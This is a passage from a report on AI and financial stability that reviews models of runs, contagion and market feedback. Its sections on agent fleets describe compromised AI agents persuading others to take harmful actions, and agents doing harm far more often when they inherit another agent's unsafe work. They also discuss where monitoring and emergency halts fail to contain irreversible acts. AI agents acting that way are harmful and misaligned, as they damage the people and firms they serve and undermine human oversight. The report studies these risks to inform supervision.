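| Term | Meaning | When it rises, r | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | Share of institutions using AI | rises | 0.70 | Growing similarity of reported portfolios |
| ρ | How far AI signals share the same error | rises | 0.60 | AI users' returns differ less from one another |
| β | How far a wrong price changes real value | rises | 0.28 | How long gaps between price and estimated value last |
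| λ′ | How far a trade moves the price | falls | none given | – |

Meng and Chen estimate ρ by comparing pairs of institutions. Returns varied 36% less within pairs of AI users than within other pairs. In the model, the variation that remains is 1 − ρ², so 1 − ρ² = 0.64 and ρ = 0.6. Combining this with their other estimates, they put r between 0.15 and 0.35. The multiplier is then between 1.18 and 1.54, which gives their figure of 18–54% larger losses in extreme events. They calculated this figure by putting estimates into the formula, and nobody observed losses of that size.

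The estimates are fragile. The three numbers multiply to about 0.12, so r ranges from 0.15 to 0.35 only if λ′ ranges from about 0.78 down to 0.34. Meng and Chen acknowledge that their method for β can't separate the feedback from ordinary learning by investors. For φ, they infer AI use partly from portfolios becoming more alike, which can have other causes. In their simulation, the share of institutions using AI levelled off at about 0.4. With that share and the same values for the other terms, the range would be roughly 10–25%.

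The model also provides weak support for the claim that AI erodes market depth, the market's capacity to absorb trades without large price changes. Meng and Chen define λ as price impact, the inverse of depth, and in their equations it falls as AI spreads. By that definition the market becomes deeper, yet they describe the change as a loss of depth. Dividing by λ′ also makes the loop stronger when trades move prices less, which is odd for a loop that operates through prices.

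The numerator of r is easier to defend. If β is zero, so is r, however alike the AI systems are. Shared errors then make prices noisier but do not amplify themselves. The model also predicts that a market dominated by similar AI systems would usually look calmer than a varied one but have worse extremes. In Meng and Chen's simulations of 500 institutions, the largest fall was 13.8% with few, fairly dissimilar AI traders and 39.8% with many similar ones.

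In the model, fund managers who rely on AI get worse at judging assets themselves, much as the benefits agency's staff lost their skills. This makes it harder for them to stop relying on it. The simulated market took about 8 years to become dominated by AI. The return took more than 15 years, even after the career pressure that had pushed managers towards AI was gone.

### If investors can wait, watch and learn

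Real investors don't all choose at one moment. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Ruaño and Rajan, 2026) reports that depositors at Silicon Valley Bank had withdrawn 24.3% of deposits before regulators seized it in March 2023, and contrasts this with a one-shot model that it says predicts withdrawals of more than 99%. The paper's calculation is unreliable, because depositors in its version of the model withdraw if their signal is below a threshold, yet nearly all the signals are set far above it. But the paper plausibly explains the gap by noting that coordination takes time, that many depositors had not yet acted, and that the seizure cut the run short. The run model captures a little of this through p, the chance of getting out in time, but it can't show a run speeding up or an authority intervening partway through.

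It also leaves out the order in which investors leave. Danielsson recounts that when the investment firm Archegos failed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. If the first to leave get the best prices, a bank has more reason to run when its rivals are fast, even if its view of the system hasn't changed. This would add to the effect of speed in the formula.

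*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) is the most direct test of repeated choice. It gave 15 AI depositors up to twelve rounds to withdraw from a bank that would survive if enough of them stayed. To meet withdrawals, the bank used its cash and then sold assets at a discount, so each withdrawal left it weaker. The bank failed in 77% of runs overall. All the depositors in a run used the same language model, and the bank failed in every run with four of the seven models but in none with DeepSeek.

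The payoffs were identical, so c/b can't explain the difference. Nor did each model have a fixed tendency to run or stay. When Fu and colleagues had the agents decide whether to renew loans to a borrower, the DeepSeek agents failed in all five trials, while the Claude agents, which had lost the bank every time, succeeded in three of five. With only five trials for each model and setting, the exact rates are uncertain, but results this far apart are hard to reconcile with a stable trait. To use the threshold formula, a supervisor would have to find out how a particular AI behaves in a particular market.

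Repeated choice can also help prevent runs. In another version, depositors could form a coalition whose members committed to staying temporarily. The failure rate dropped to 26%, and the average probability of withdrawing among depositors who hadn't joined stayed near 20%, whereas without coalitions it climbed towards 53%. Investors who see each other's actions can therefore coordinate on staying as well as on running, which a model with a single simultaneous choice can't show.

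Regulation may also change how investors behave. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) apply the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people's decision rules depend on their environment, so a new regulation alters the behaviour it was designed around. For AI investors that learn, c/b and the quality of signals would not stay fixed for long. In the 2026 slides, Danielsson gives the example of an AI that is more likely to run if it expects official help to come too late, so slow rescues could cause the runs they are meant to stop.

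Outside finance, the run model applies where leaving damages what remains for others. In Fu and colleagues' third setting, by contrast, waiting did no lasting damage. Agents could pledge money to a project that went ahead only if enough of them joined, with refunds if it didn't, and 77% of the projects launched. Hospitals that share data to train a common AI system could face a run, because each withdrawal makes the system worse for the others. If hospitals are only slow to join, the more likely problem is that the project never starts.

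### The case for varied AI systems

If similar signals make self-fulfilling runs possible, AI systems that receive different signals should make them rarer, and the models support this. Investors who rely on varied private signals are harder to predict, which by Angeletos and Werning's condition favours a single outcome. Basak and colleagues find that the worst possible run shrinks when information is less similar. In Meng and Chen's model, independent errors bring ρ to zero and remove the amplification completely. Danielsson likewise regards human investors as a steadying influence because they differ more from one another than AI systems do.

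But in Sákovics and Steiner's method, the threshold depends on the average of c/b, weighted by each group's influence, so different objectives among AI investors help only if they lower that average. In an all-AI market where half the investors have a c/b of 0.3 and half have 0.7, the threshold is 0.5, the same as if they all had 0.5. If half have 0.2 and half have 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.35. A few large funds that can comfortably wait out a crisis would therefore help more than many small ones with assorted goals.

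Varied signals protect sound institutions from panic, but they also don't help a system whose resilience has already fallen below the threshold. Investors there run because they can expect to do worse by staying, and accurate AI systems would each reach that conclusion independently.

Diversity among AI models may also be hard to achieve. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the cost of computing power, skilled staff and data favours a few large vendors, and they want the authorities to run engines from several vendors, trained on different data. Training on different data matters as well as using different vendors. Danielsson notes that even freely downloadable models, which widen the choice of supplier, learn from much the same data as the leading commercial ones. Two banks with different vendors may therefore still sell on the same signal, although how alike the models are would have to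 be measured.

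## Models of contagion among people and AI agents

Errors and faults can pass from one person or AI agent to the next, as a disease does, whereas investors in a run react to one another at roughly the same time. Two papers from 2026 model how AI affects this spread. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) follows errors that travel from AI to people and back into AI. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) studies many AI agents built on one foundation model, a general-purpose model that many firms adapt to their own tasks. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper gives only their own views.

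### The reproduction number

An epidemic's reproduction number, R, is the average number of others that each case infects. It is the gain of the feedback loop in which cases cause more cases. If R is 0.8, 100 initial cases lead to about 500 cases in total, and if R is above 1, each round of infections is larger than the last.

When errors have several kinds of carrier, a model must include transmission within and between each kind, rather than a single average. Suppose each error that people hold gives rise to 0.5 errors among other people and 0.6 in AI systems, while each AI error gives rise to 0.5 in other AI systems and 0.6 among people. Errors would die out in either group alone, because each would lead to only 0.5 more, but they can spread across the two groups together because each leads to 1.1 more in total. These four numbers form a matrix, and 1.1 is its spectral radius, the factor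 by which the total number of errors is eventually multiplied in each round. Errors die out if the spectral radius is below 1 and spread if it is above 1.

A reproduction number (R) above 1 means that an outbreak grows at first, but it is little help in predicting how the outbreak will end. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that R among language-model agents fell below 1 as uninfected agents became scarce.

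### AI errors that return through people

Bos and Bosi begin with a separate equation for each person in a social network. They then prove that the averages determine the long-run outcome as long as errors don't explode, because people who listen to one another grow more alike and the AI retrains on what society as a whole produces. Two equations remain:

e(t+1) = (1 − δ)·[(1 − µ)·α·e(t) + µ·q(t)]

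q(t+1) = γ·q(t) + (1 − γ)·e(t)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e | Average error in what people believe |
| q | Error in what the AI produces |
| δ | Share of error that people remove each round by checking or forgetting |
| µ | Share of people's information that comes from AI |
| α | Factor by which errors grow as people pass them on, for example through reposting and ranking algorithms |
| γ | Weight of the AI's previous error when it retrains; the rest, 1 − γ, comes from society |

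"Error" here means the distance between a belief and the truth. Bos and Bosi measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one probability distribution differs from another.

To see when the loop amplifies, hold the AI's error at 1 and let society settle. With δ = 0.1, µ = 0.4 and α = 1.1, society's average error settles at 0.89. Society is then more accurate than the AI, so retraining on it improves the AI. With α = 1.3, society's error settles at 1.21, and retraining makes the AI worse. The dividing line is where society ends up exactly as wrong as the AI, which gives the condition for stability:

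(1 − δ)·[(1 − µ)·α + µ] < 1

The left-hand side is 0.95 for α = 1.1 and 1.06 for α = 1.3. This agrees with Bos and Bosi's Proposition 2, where the boundary is m + b = 1. In their notation, m = (1 − δ)(1 − µ)α is the error people pass to one another and b = (1 − δ)µ is the error that enters from AI.

The growth rate depends on γ as well as on the left-hand side. With α = 1.3, errors grow by 2.4% a round if γ is 0.8, doubling in about 30 rounds, and by 3.7% a round if γ is 0.5, doubling in about 19. The condition for stability does not include γ, so if the AI learns from society at all, learning more slowly only delays the outcome.

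That result depends on how Bos and Bosi treat old data. They describe γ as the share of initial or previous data, but their equation assigns this share the AI's latest error, as if stored texts became less accurate whenever the model did. If the AI instead kept a store of accurate human text and drew half its training data from it, the condition would become m + 0.5·b < 1, and the left-hand side for α = 1.3 would fall from 1.06 to 0.88. Clean archives would then stabilise a system that is unstable under the original equations. Laboratory experiments on retraining can test whether archives have this effect.

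Bos and Bosi concentrate on a different remedy, in which a regulator filters out a share κ of the AI's error before it reaches people. This multiplies b by 1 − κ. Solving for the κ that just restores stability gives what they call the policy frontier:

κ* = 1 − [1 − α(1 − δ)(1 − µ)] / [(1 − δ)µ]

For α = 1.3, the regulator has to remove a little over 17% of the AI's error. For α = 1.1, the formula gives a negative number, so no filtering is necessary.

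### The effect of greater reliance on AI

In Bos and Bosi's formula, the required filtering falls as a society relies more on AI, wherever any filtering is required. They conclude instead that it rises. In the table, δ stays at 0.1 and α at 1.3 while the share of information that comes from AI increases.

| Share from AI (µ) | (1 − δ)·[(1 − µ)·α + µ] | Filtering must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.14 | No amount is enough |
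| 20% | 1.12 | 64% |
| 40% | 1.06 | 17% |
| 60% | 1.01 | 1.5% |
| 80% | 0.95 | None needed |

Whenever α is above 1, more AI use lowers the left-hand side because AI content replaces some of what people pass on to each other. People multiply an error by α when they pass it on, while AI content enters at its original size. In the first row, people amplify errors so much among themselves that even perfect AI output would not stop the growth.

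In this model, AI cannot destabilise a society that would have been stable without it, as long as people check as much as before. A society is stable without AI if α(1 − δ) is below 1. The left-hand side of the condition is a weighted average of α(1 − δ) and 1 − δ, and if both are below 1, so is any average of them. Bos and Bosi prove that κ* rises with µ when α(1 − δ) is below 1, but κ* is always negative in that range.

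Two changes would restore Bos and Bosi's conclusion. If ranking algorithms boosted AI content by more than α, greater AI use would raise the left-hand side. People might also check less as AI use grows. Bos and Bosi model checking as a choice that takes effort and is more rewarding when one's contacts check too, which is a strategic complementarity. They assume that checking becomes less rewarding as AI content becomes more common or less accurate. Suppose α is 1.1 and µ rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If δ stays at 0.1, the left-hand side falls slightly, from 0.95 to 0.94. If the rise in µ also makes people check so much less that δ drops to 0.03, the left-hand side rises to 1.01 and the system becomes unstable.

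This is the most plausible route from AI use to instability in the model, but it depends on the assumed sign of the relationship between δ and AI error. People who catch an AI in repeated mistakes may start to check more, in which case δ would rise with AI error and the loop would stabilise. Observing how much users check AI output as its quality changes would do more to settle this than further work on the equations.

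The value of α matters just as much. Bos and Bosi derive their equations by assuming that people average what they hear, which does not by itself enlarge errors. They add α to represent reposting and ranking, but do not estimate it. With α = 1, the left-hand side is 1 − δ, so the system is stable however much people use AI. The derivation also assumes that beliefs are close to the truth. A left-hand side above 1 therefore means only that small errors start to grow, not that they lead to the "informational collapse" the paper describes.

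The shape of the network does not change the threshold, but it affects how long local errors last. The network's second-largest eigenvalue measures how divided a society is. With α = 1.1 and µ = 0.4, differences between groups fall below 1% of their initial size within 3 rounds in a well-mixed society (eigenvalue 0.2) and within 8 in a strongly divided one (eigenvalue 0.9). If most people listen to a small core of platforms and influential accounts, errors that start in the core also have more influence in the long run. Bos and Bosi show that a regulator with a fixed budget does better by filtering the core than by filtering everyone equally.

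### Losses that a larger fleet does not average out

Nagaraj and Lee use "fleet" to mean a population of agents that take actions, such as making payments or changing software. Each agent makes mistakes independently of the others, and all are exposed to a common shock, such as a faulty update to the foundation model they share.

Their measure of risk is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Let w be the share of cases that count as the worst, p the probability of the shock (no larger than w), M the loss per agent when it strikes, and i the average loss from independent mistakes. As the fleet grows, expected shortfall per agent approaches

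M·p/w + i

In the example, M = 1, p = 0.03, w = 0.05 and i = 0.15. The shock occurs in 3% of all cases, and these all fall within the worst 5%, so they make up 60% of the worst cases. The formula therefore gives an average loss of 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75 in the worst 5% of cases, compared with 0.18 across all cases. Without the shock, the average loss in the worst cases would be 0.15, because independent mistakes average out. The formula does not include fleet size, so the floor is the same for a thousand agents as for a million.

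Spreading the agents over several foundation models lowers the floor if the models fail independently. With the same numbers, two models reduce it from 0.75 to 0.66, and ten reduce it to 0.32. The figures for two and ten models are this report's own calculations, and they are optimistic for a market in which a few suppliers train on similar data.

### Faults that pass from agent to agent

Nagaraj and Lee treat contagion separately from the common shock. If an agent has links to c others on average, through shared passwords or tools for instance, and a fault crosses each link with probability x, then R = c·x. Below 1, the expected number of affected agents stays small however large the fleet. Above 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a share S of the fleet, where

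S = 1 − e^(−R·S)

This gives 31% of the fleet for R = 1.2, 64% for R = 1.6 and 80% for R = 2. The share rises fastest just above the threshold, so a supervisor who can only estimate R roughly will find it hard to predict the share there.

Segmentation, which divides the fleet into isolated groups, limits the damage. Nagaraj and Lee model its effect in two ways. In their static model, R inside each group stays the same, so with R = 2, four groups cap an outbreak at a quarter of 80%, or 20% of the fleet. In their model of events over time, four groups cut R itself from 2 to 0.5, and no large outbreak can happen. The models differ in what they assume happens to the links between groups. If a firm removes these links without replacing them, each agent has fewer links and R falls. If agents replace each lost link with a new one inside their own group, R stays the same. A supervisor who required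 segmentation would need to check whether agents had replaced the lost links.

The cap also holds only for outbreaks that begin in a single group. An attacker who can plant the fault in all four groups at once can still reach the original 80%.

Variety among models affects x because an attack written for one model may fail on another. Suppose a fleet has R = 2 when all its agents run the same model. If the fleet is instead split evenly between two models, mixed at random, and the attack never crosses between them, R drops to 1. If the attack crosses half as easily as it spreads within a model, R drops to 1.5, and an outbreak can still reach 58% of the fleet.

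Agents can also persuade one another to take harmful actions. A compromised agent may send a request that looks authorised, and the recipient then acts on it with its own legitimate permissions. Nagaraj and Lee model these messages as a second network with its own reproduction number, which they add to that of the technical network. A fleet with 0.8 from technical links and 0.4 from persuasion has R = 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1 for sustained spread, but an audit of the technical links alone would have passed it.

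The sum is correct only if a persuaded agent spreads the fault by both routes. If it can pass on only the message, the larger of the two numbers applies, and this fleet would be safe at 0.8. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the sum is usually closer to reality when agents share a workspace, because the harmful act is often writing something that other agents will read. They add that a persuasive pretext targets a task rather than a particular model, so variety among models may offer little protection.

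Some evidence suggests that agents adopt harmful plans more readily than they invent them. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that agents did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks but in 40–95% of cases when they inherited another agent's unsafe work. A low rate of harm when agents work alone is therefore weak evidence about R. However, the study did not demonstrate a self-sustaining cascade.

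### Agents that defer to one another

Agents may copy one another without any fault passing between them, as when one trading agent takes a larger position because the others have. Nagaraj and Lee model this by adding a fraction λ of the other agents' average loss to each agent's loss. Copying then multiplies the fleet's average loss by 1/(1 − λ), the formula for loop gain. In the example above, λ = 0.6 raises the floor from 0.75 to about 1.88.

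Without a common shock, steady copying raises the average loss of a large fleet but does not make the loss more variable, because independent mistakes cancel out before the multiplier acts on them. Nagaraj and Lee therefore warn against calling communication between agents a systemic risk unless one says what it amplifies.

The result changes if agents defer more under stress. Suppose every agent runs on a different model and makes only independent mistakes, but λ rises from 0.1 in normal times to 0.6 in the 3% of periods that are stressful. The average loss per agent then rises from 0.17 to 0.38 under stress. Expected shortfall is 0.29, well above the overall average of 0.17, and adding agents does not reduce it. Using different models, the standard remedy for monoculture, has no effect here because the agents share only their surroundings and a tendency to follow one another under stress.

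Splitting the agents into groups that face separate conditions would help, though slowly. The gap between expected shortfall and the average falls from 0.12 to 0.02 with 16 groups, and only to 0.01 with 64. In a market-wide panic, the groups would also no longer face separate conditions. Designing agents so that λ does not rise under stress would address the cause. Nagaraj and Lee describe this rise as an untested conjecture and propose testing it by giving agents less time or conflicting information.

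### Cascades over time

To model cascades as they unfold, Nagaraj and Lee use a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. It is a common model for earthquakes and their aftershocks. If a harmful event sets off η others on average, the long-run rate of events is

baseline rate / (1 − η)

This is the same multiplier as for loop gain, so the rate has no finite limit once η reaches 1. Splitting a fleet with η = 1.5 into two unlinked groups lowers η to 0.75, and the fleet then settles at four times the baseline rate.

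In the network model, an agent catches a fault only once, so an outbreak ends when no new agents are left to infect. In the Hawkes model, the same agent can fail repeatedly, so failures keep growing without limit if each one triggers more than one other on average. The network model fits better when a firm shuts down every compromised agent, and the Hawkes model fits better when the firm restarts them with the same weakness.

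The value of η is hardest to measure when it is close to 1, which is also when measuring it matters most. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, the event rate at η = 0.95 varied so much that they left it out of their accuracy check, even though they had set η themselves. A supervisor would have to infer η from a short record of real incidents.

### The limits of monitoring and halts

Nagaraj and Lee's main policy claim is that only measures taken beforehand can remove the risk of many agents failing together in a way that nobody can undo, such as making payments that cannot be recalled or deleting a database that has no copy. They hold that monitoring and emergency halts cannot remove this risk.

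The static version of the argument gives a second floor. Let g be the share of agents exposed to the common shock. An exposed agent commits the irreversible act with probability φ if the shock occurs, and any agent does so with a small probability φ₀ otherwise. Prevention of strength c removes that share of the extra risk. If each act causes a loss of θ, expected shortfall per agent approaches

θ·[φ₀ + g·(φ − φ₀)·(1 − c)·p/w]

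Nagaraj and Lee set θ = 1, φ = 0.5 and φ₀ = 0.01, with p and w as before. If every agent is exposed and there is no prevention, the floor is 0.30.

| Change | Floor |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Twice as many agents | 0.30 |
| Better detection after the act | 0.30 |
| Half as many agents exposed | 0.16 |
| Prevention that removes half the extra risk | 0.16 |
| Both of the last two | 0.08 |

The time-based version of Nagaraj and Lee's model assumes that irreversible failures occur randomly at a rate h, so the chance of at least one within T years is 1 − e^(−hT). For example, if h were 2% a year, the chance over ten years would be 18%, and halving h would cut it to about 10%. They argue that no policy of monitoring and intervention changes h, so the probability of eventually leaving the safe region is the same under every such policy.

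This conclusion depends on three assumptions. The first is that review can't intercept an irreversible act, which Nagaraj and Lee state as an axiom for single agents and as an assumption for fleets. The conclusion depends mostly on this one, since a control that is assumed to act too late cannot reduce the harm. If monitoring in fact caught 30% of the acts before they were complete, the floor would fall by 30%, from 0.30 to 0.21.

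They also assume commit-exogeneity, meaning that the rate of irreversible failures does not depend on what the monitor does. This rules out warnings that the monitor could use to prevent a failure. Suppose a faulty model usually produces odd but harmless output for an hour before it does anything irreversible. A monitor that noticed the output and suspended the fleet would lower h, contrary to the assumption. The assumption is much more reasonable if the failure comes without warning, as it might in a planned attack.

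The static model's remaining assumption is that the shock reaches all exposed agents within a single period, so a halt could not save any of them. Real failures may take longer. If a faulty update caused a thousand agents to send wrong payments at an even pace over an hour, a halt after six minutes would prevent 90% of them, although nobody could recall the payments already sent. A halt can therefore limit the failure across the fleet even when each agent's act is irreversible. Faster agents leave less time to halt them, and this is where the argument about delay applies most directly to AI.

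The claim also depends on what counts as monitoring. Nagaraj and Lee class requiring a person to approve every high-risk medical decision as prevention, because the agent cannot complete the act alone. They class releasing an update to a few agents first as reducing g. Both measures need somebody who watches and can stop the process, so the practical advice is narrower than the claim that monitoring fails. The advice is that checks on irreversible acts have to come before the act and must not depend on an alarm.

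Even limits on exposure can fail if agents persuade one another. Suppose a firm gives a dangerous permission to only 10% of its agents, but agents can persuade others to become exposed in the same way. In Nagaraj and Lee's equations, the exposed share rises to about 18% if the combined reproduction number is 0.5, and to 67% if it is 1.5. They therefore include limits on which agents may contact which others among the measures that work.

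### Monitoring when harm is reversible

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, monitoring and reversal both reduce losses from harm that can be undone. If review stops 60% of harmful actions and staff can reverse half the damage from the rest, 20% of the harm remains. Monitoring can also weaken a cascade. If η is 1.5 and review blocks 40% of harmful actions before other agents react to them, η falls to 0.9 and the cascade dies out. Intervening after other agents have reacted would undo the same errors but would not lower η.

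The capacity to contain harm can disappear when it is most needed. Nagaraj and Lee compare the harm that agents could do with the harm that controls could contain in the time available. In their example, agents can cause up to 1 unit of harm in their normal role, and controls can contain 1.5.

| | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that agents could do | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Harm that controls could contain | 1.5 | 0.6 |
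| Spare capacity | 1.2 | −1.6 |

Under stress, agents use previously unused powers and reviewers fall behind, so a surplus of oversight capacity turns into a shortfall even though no one has redesigned the agents or the controls. This might happen in a hospital if an unfamiliar illness confused its AI triage system while filling the wards. Testing human oversight on ordinary days would not reveal the problem.

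Nagaraj and Lee say that all the parameters in their examples are illustrative, and none comes from a real deployment. Their simulations confirm the algebra but don't test whether real fleets behave this way. The probability of a common shock may be the hardest parameter to estimate, because a fleet's whole history may contain one such event or none. Some of the others are easier. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), for example, reconstructs the links between agents from message logs and models the chance that a falsehood crosses each one.

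Agents that fail together may share a faulty model, infect one another or defer to one another under stress. All three produce the same pattern in total losses, so even good data on those totals would not show which mechanism was at work. The remedies differ, since using varied models helps against a shared fault but not against deference. Nagaraj and Lee suggest changing which agents may communicate, or how readily they defer, and observing whether losses still move together. A firm can run that experiment on its own agents, but a market supervisor usually has to rely on the data the market produces.

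## Telling from market data which loop dominates

A market supervisor can see prices and trading volumes, but not which traders are following the crowd and which are betting against it, so the supervisor has to infer the dominant loop from its effects. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, proves that in a simple market most of the usual risk figures are useless for identifying the dominant loop, but the order of gains and losses is informative.

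### Two markets with the same volatility

Aldridge models an automated exchange for digital assets, where a formula raises the price when traders buy and lowers it when they sell. Some traders herd, buying after a rise and selling after a fall, while others do the opposite. The return in each period, meaning the proportional change in price, is

r(t) = β·sign(r(t−1)) + news

The sign is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. News is random, equally likely to be good or bad, with a standard deviation of s. β is the price impact of the herd minus that of the traders who oppose it. If β is positive, herding dominates and the loop amplifies. If it is negative, the loop stabilises. These traders buy or sell the same amount however large the last move was, so β is not a loop gain.

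The table follows from Aldridge's formulas, with normally distributed news.

| | Herding (β = s) | Trading against the move (β = −s) |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility (standard deviation of returns) | 1.41s | 1.41s |
| Periods with a fall larger than s | 26% | 26% |
| Chance that the next return has the same sign | 84% | 16% |
| Average run of falls of any size | 6.3 periods | 1.2 periods |
| Average run of falls larger than s | 2.0 periods | 1.02 periods |

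Volatility is the same in both markets because rises and falls are equally common. The feedback pushes the price up in half of all periods and down in the other half. Changing the sign of β changes which periods get which push, but not the distribution of returns. Value-at-risk, the loss that a market exceeds in only a small share of periods, is therefore the same too. So is turnover, since a herd trades as much as an equally large group of opponents.

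Aldridge counts every fall, however small, as stress in the headline contrast of 6.3 periods of stress against 1.2. If only falls larger than s are counted, the contrast narrows to 2.0 against 1.02.

Monitoring each firm separately can be misleading. In the model, a herd-follower sells half of a full position after each fall, so it holds nothing after two falls and its own losses stop. Its records show only brief stress, although its selling has prolonged the stress for everyone else. Macroprudential supervision is meant to catch such effects on the wider system, which microprudential supervision of individual firms can miss.

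### What the order of returns reveals

Returns of +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1 have the same average, volatility and worst loss as +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1. Only the order differs, and moves tend to continue in the first series and reverse in the second. Aldridge's test counts how often a return has the same sign as the one before, and indicates herding if this happens more than half the time.

The test is wrong with probability of at most δ if the number of observations is at least

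9·(s/β)²·ln(1/δ)

If β is half of s and the supervisor accepts a 5% chance of error, this is 9 × 4 × 3.0, or about 108 observations, which is four and a half days of hourly data in a market that never closes. The formula gives a cautious guarantee, and calculating the error directly shows that 17 observations are enough. But weak feedback is much harder to detect. If β is a tenth of s, the formula requires about 2,700 observations, which is almost four months of hourly data or more than ten years of daily data. Aldridge proves that the number of observations needed grows with the square of s/β, whatever test is used.

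The answer is less clear in real data. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) studied about 17,240 hourly returns for each of three cryptocurrencies. They calculated the variance ratio, which is the variance of two-hour returns divided by twice the variance of one-hour returns, and is above 1 if price moves tend to continue. It was between 1.010 and 1.017, too close to 1 to rule out chance. Yet hours with losses above 2% came in runs averaging 1.09 to 1.13 hours, longer than the 1.02 to 1.04 expected if such hours were independent. The runs were longer because turbulent hours tended to follow turbulent hours, whichever way prices moved, so long runs of heavy losses do not prove herding.

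A market with a ratio near 1 can still be fragile. Because β is a difference, it is close to zero both in a market with hardly any feedback traders and in one where a large herd faces equally large opposition. The second market is much more fragile, since it becomes a herding market as soon as the opposition leaves.

The test also assumes that β is constant. Suppose β is −s/2 in 95 of every 100 periods and +s in the five crisis periods. Signs then repeat about 34% of the time overall, so the test indicates a stabilising market. Supervisors would have to apply it separately to stressed periods, which provide far fewer observations. Aldridge also assumes that news is symmetric and that one period's news is independent of the next. If bad news arrives in instalments, signs repeat without any herding. Even a correct result doesn't show whether AI systems or people are responsible.

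### Why profit-seeking traders join the herd

Aldridge next lets profit-seeking traders choose whether to trade with the herd, trade against it or stay out. Those who trade open a position, close it one period later and pay a fee. A trader's own effect on the price cancels out on average over this round trip, so traders can profit only from the herd's predictable next trade. Trading with the herd is profitable if the fee is low enough. Trading against it is never worthwhile, because it loses as much as trading with the herd gains before the fee, and the fee adds to the loss.

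Riding is a strategic complement, meaning that it becomes more profitable as more traders do it, because more riders make price moves more likely to continue. In Aldridge's example, the tipping point is about 21% of the available traders. When 15% of the learning agents started as riders, almost all of them gave up riding. When 40% started as riders, 98% of the agents ended up riding, and the average run of falls lengthened from 2.62 periods to 3.59.

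This result depends on Aldridge's market having no outside measure of what the asset is worth, and so no level for the price to return to. The AI systems in this report's opening example had such a measure, so they could profit by buying as bond prices fell. The model therefore fits a speculative token better than a government bond. Aldridge notes that trading towards an external reference price could supply the missing stabilising loop.

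### How market makers leave and return

Market makers are firms that earn a small margin, called the spread, for taking the other side of people's trades. They do what leaners do but get paid for it, so they can afford to oppose the herd. In the example, market makers facing a herd with no riders shorten the average run of falls from 2.62 periods to 2.00.

Market makers lose money whenever the herd's move continues, and in the example they break even when two moves in three continue. Each market maker's trades make moves less likely to continue, which protects the others. Once there are enough riders to make market making unprofitable, each market maker that leaves adds to the losses of those that remain, so they all leave. This happens when rider capital reaches 0.51, in units where the herd trades 0.3 per period, and the average run of falls then jumps from 3.00 periods to 3.37.

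Returning becomes profitable for the market makers only once rider capital falls below 0.21, not at 0.50, because price moves continue more often when nobody is absorbing the herd's trades. The gap between the two thresholds, 0.30, equals the amount of herd trading that the market makers had absorbed. Supervisors would not bring them back just by restoring the conditions of the day before the collapse.

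Aldridge uses the model to compare two remedies. A uniform fee on all trades can drive out the riders, which brings the average run back to 2.62 periods. The fee can't shorten the run further, because it makes leaning even less attractive. A rebate to market makers keeps them in the market when there are more riders. By Aldridge's equations, raising their earnings per unit from 0.20 to 0.21 moves the exit point from 0.51 to 0.77 and the return point from 0.21 to 0.47.

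A supervisor should be cautious about these numbers because such a small payment has such a large effect. The model fixes the herd's size, but in a panic the herd would grow. With earnings of 0.20, a herd larger than 0.4 would drive the market makers out even if there were no riders. A rebate set in calm times could therefore be too small in a crisis. The model also leaves out who pays for the rebate.

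### Estimating the gain directly

The sign test shows the direction of the feedback. To estimate its strength, researchers fit the Hawkes process, also used to model cascades among AI agents, to the recorded times of price changes. The average number of further changes that each price change triggers, called the branching ratio, corresponds to loop gain. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) introduced this measure of market feedback and reported that it rose in US markets between 1998 and 2010, for reasons other than growth in trading.

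The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. The review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) describes an objection by Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud that Filimonov and Sornette had assumed the influence of past events fades faster than it does. When they let it fade slowly, they found from the same kind of data that the ratio had stayed close to 1 for years rather than rising. Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) that several biases can falsely produce a ratio near 1. For example, trading is busier at some times of day, and a model that doesn't fully allow for this treats the activity in busy hours as self-triggered.

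Even the way prices are recorded can make feedback appear where there is none. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (Hyoeun Lee, 2026) examined eight US stocks whose quotes come from more than a dozen exchanges. Because the quotes reach the central feed at slightly different times, the feed often records one price move as two, less than a millisecond apart. The fitted model treats the second as a consequence of the first. Using the raw feed roughly tripled the apparent feedback within one second.

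A high ratio may not indicate danger. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) found ratios near 1 in both calm and stressed periods, differing by only 0.0025. The basic measure also counts rises and falls together, so a market where every fall promptly triggers a recovery can have a high ratio. To separate amplifying from stabilising loops, the model has to treat rises and falls as different types of event, as Lee's does.

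### Warning signs before a tipping point

Another approach is to look for a stabilising loop that is losing strength. If a correction removes a fraction k of any deviation in each period, the autocorrelation of the deviations (how closely each resembles the last) is 1 − k. When k falls from 0.5 to 0.1, autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the variance roughly quadruples. Researchers call this critical slowing down, because the system takes longer to recover from each shock as it nears a tipping point. Rising variance alone can't show that a loop has weakened, because doubling the size of the shocks also quadruples the variance but leaves autocorrelation unchanged.

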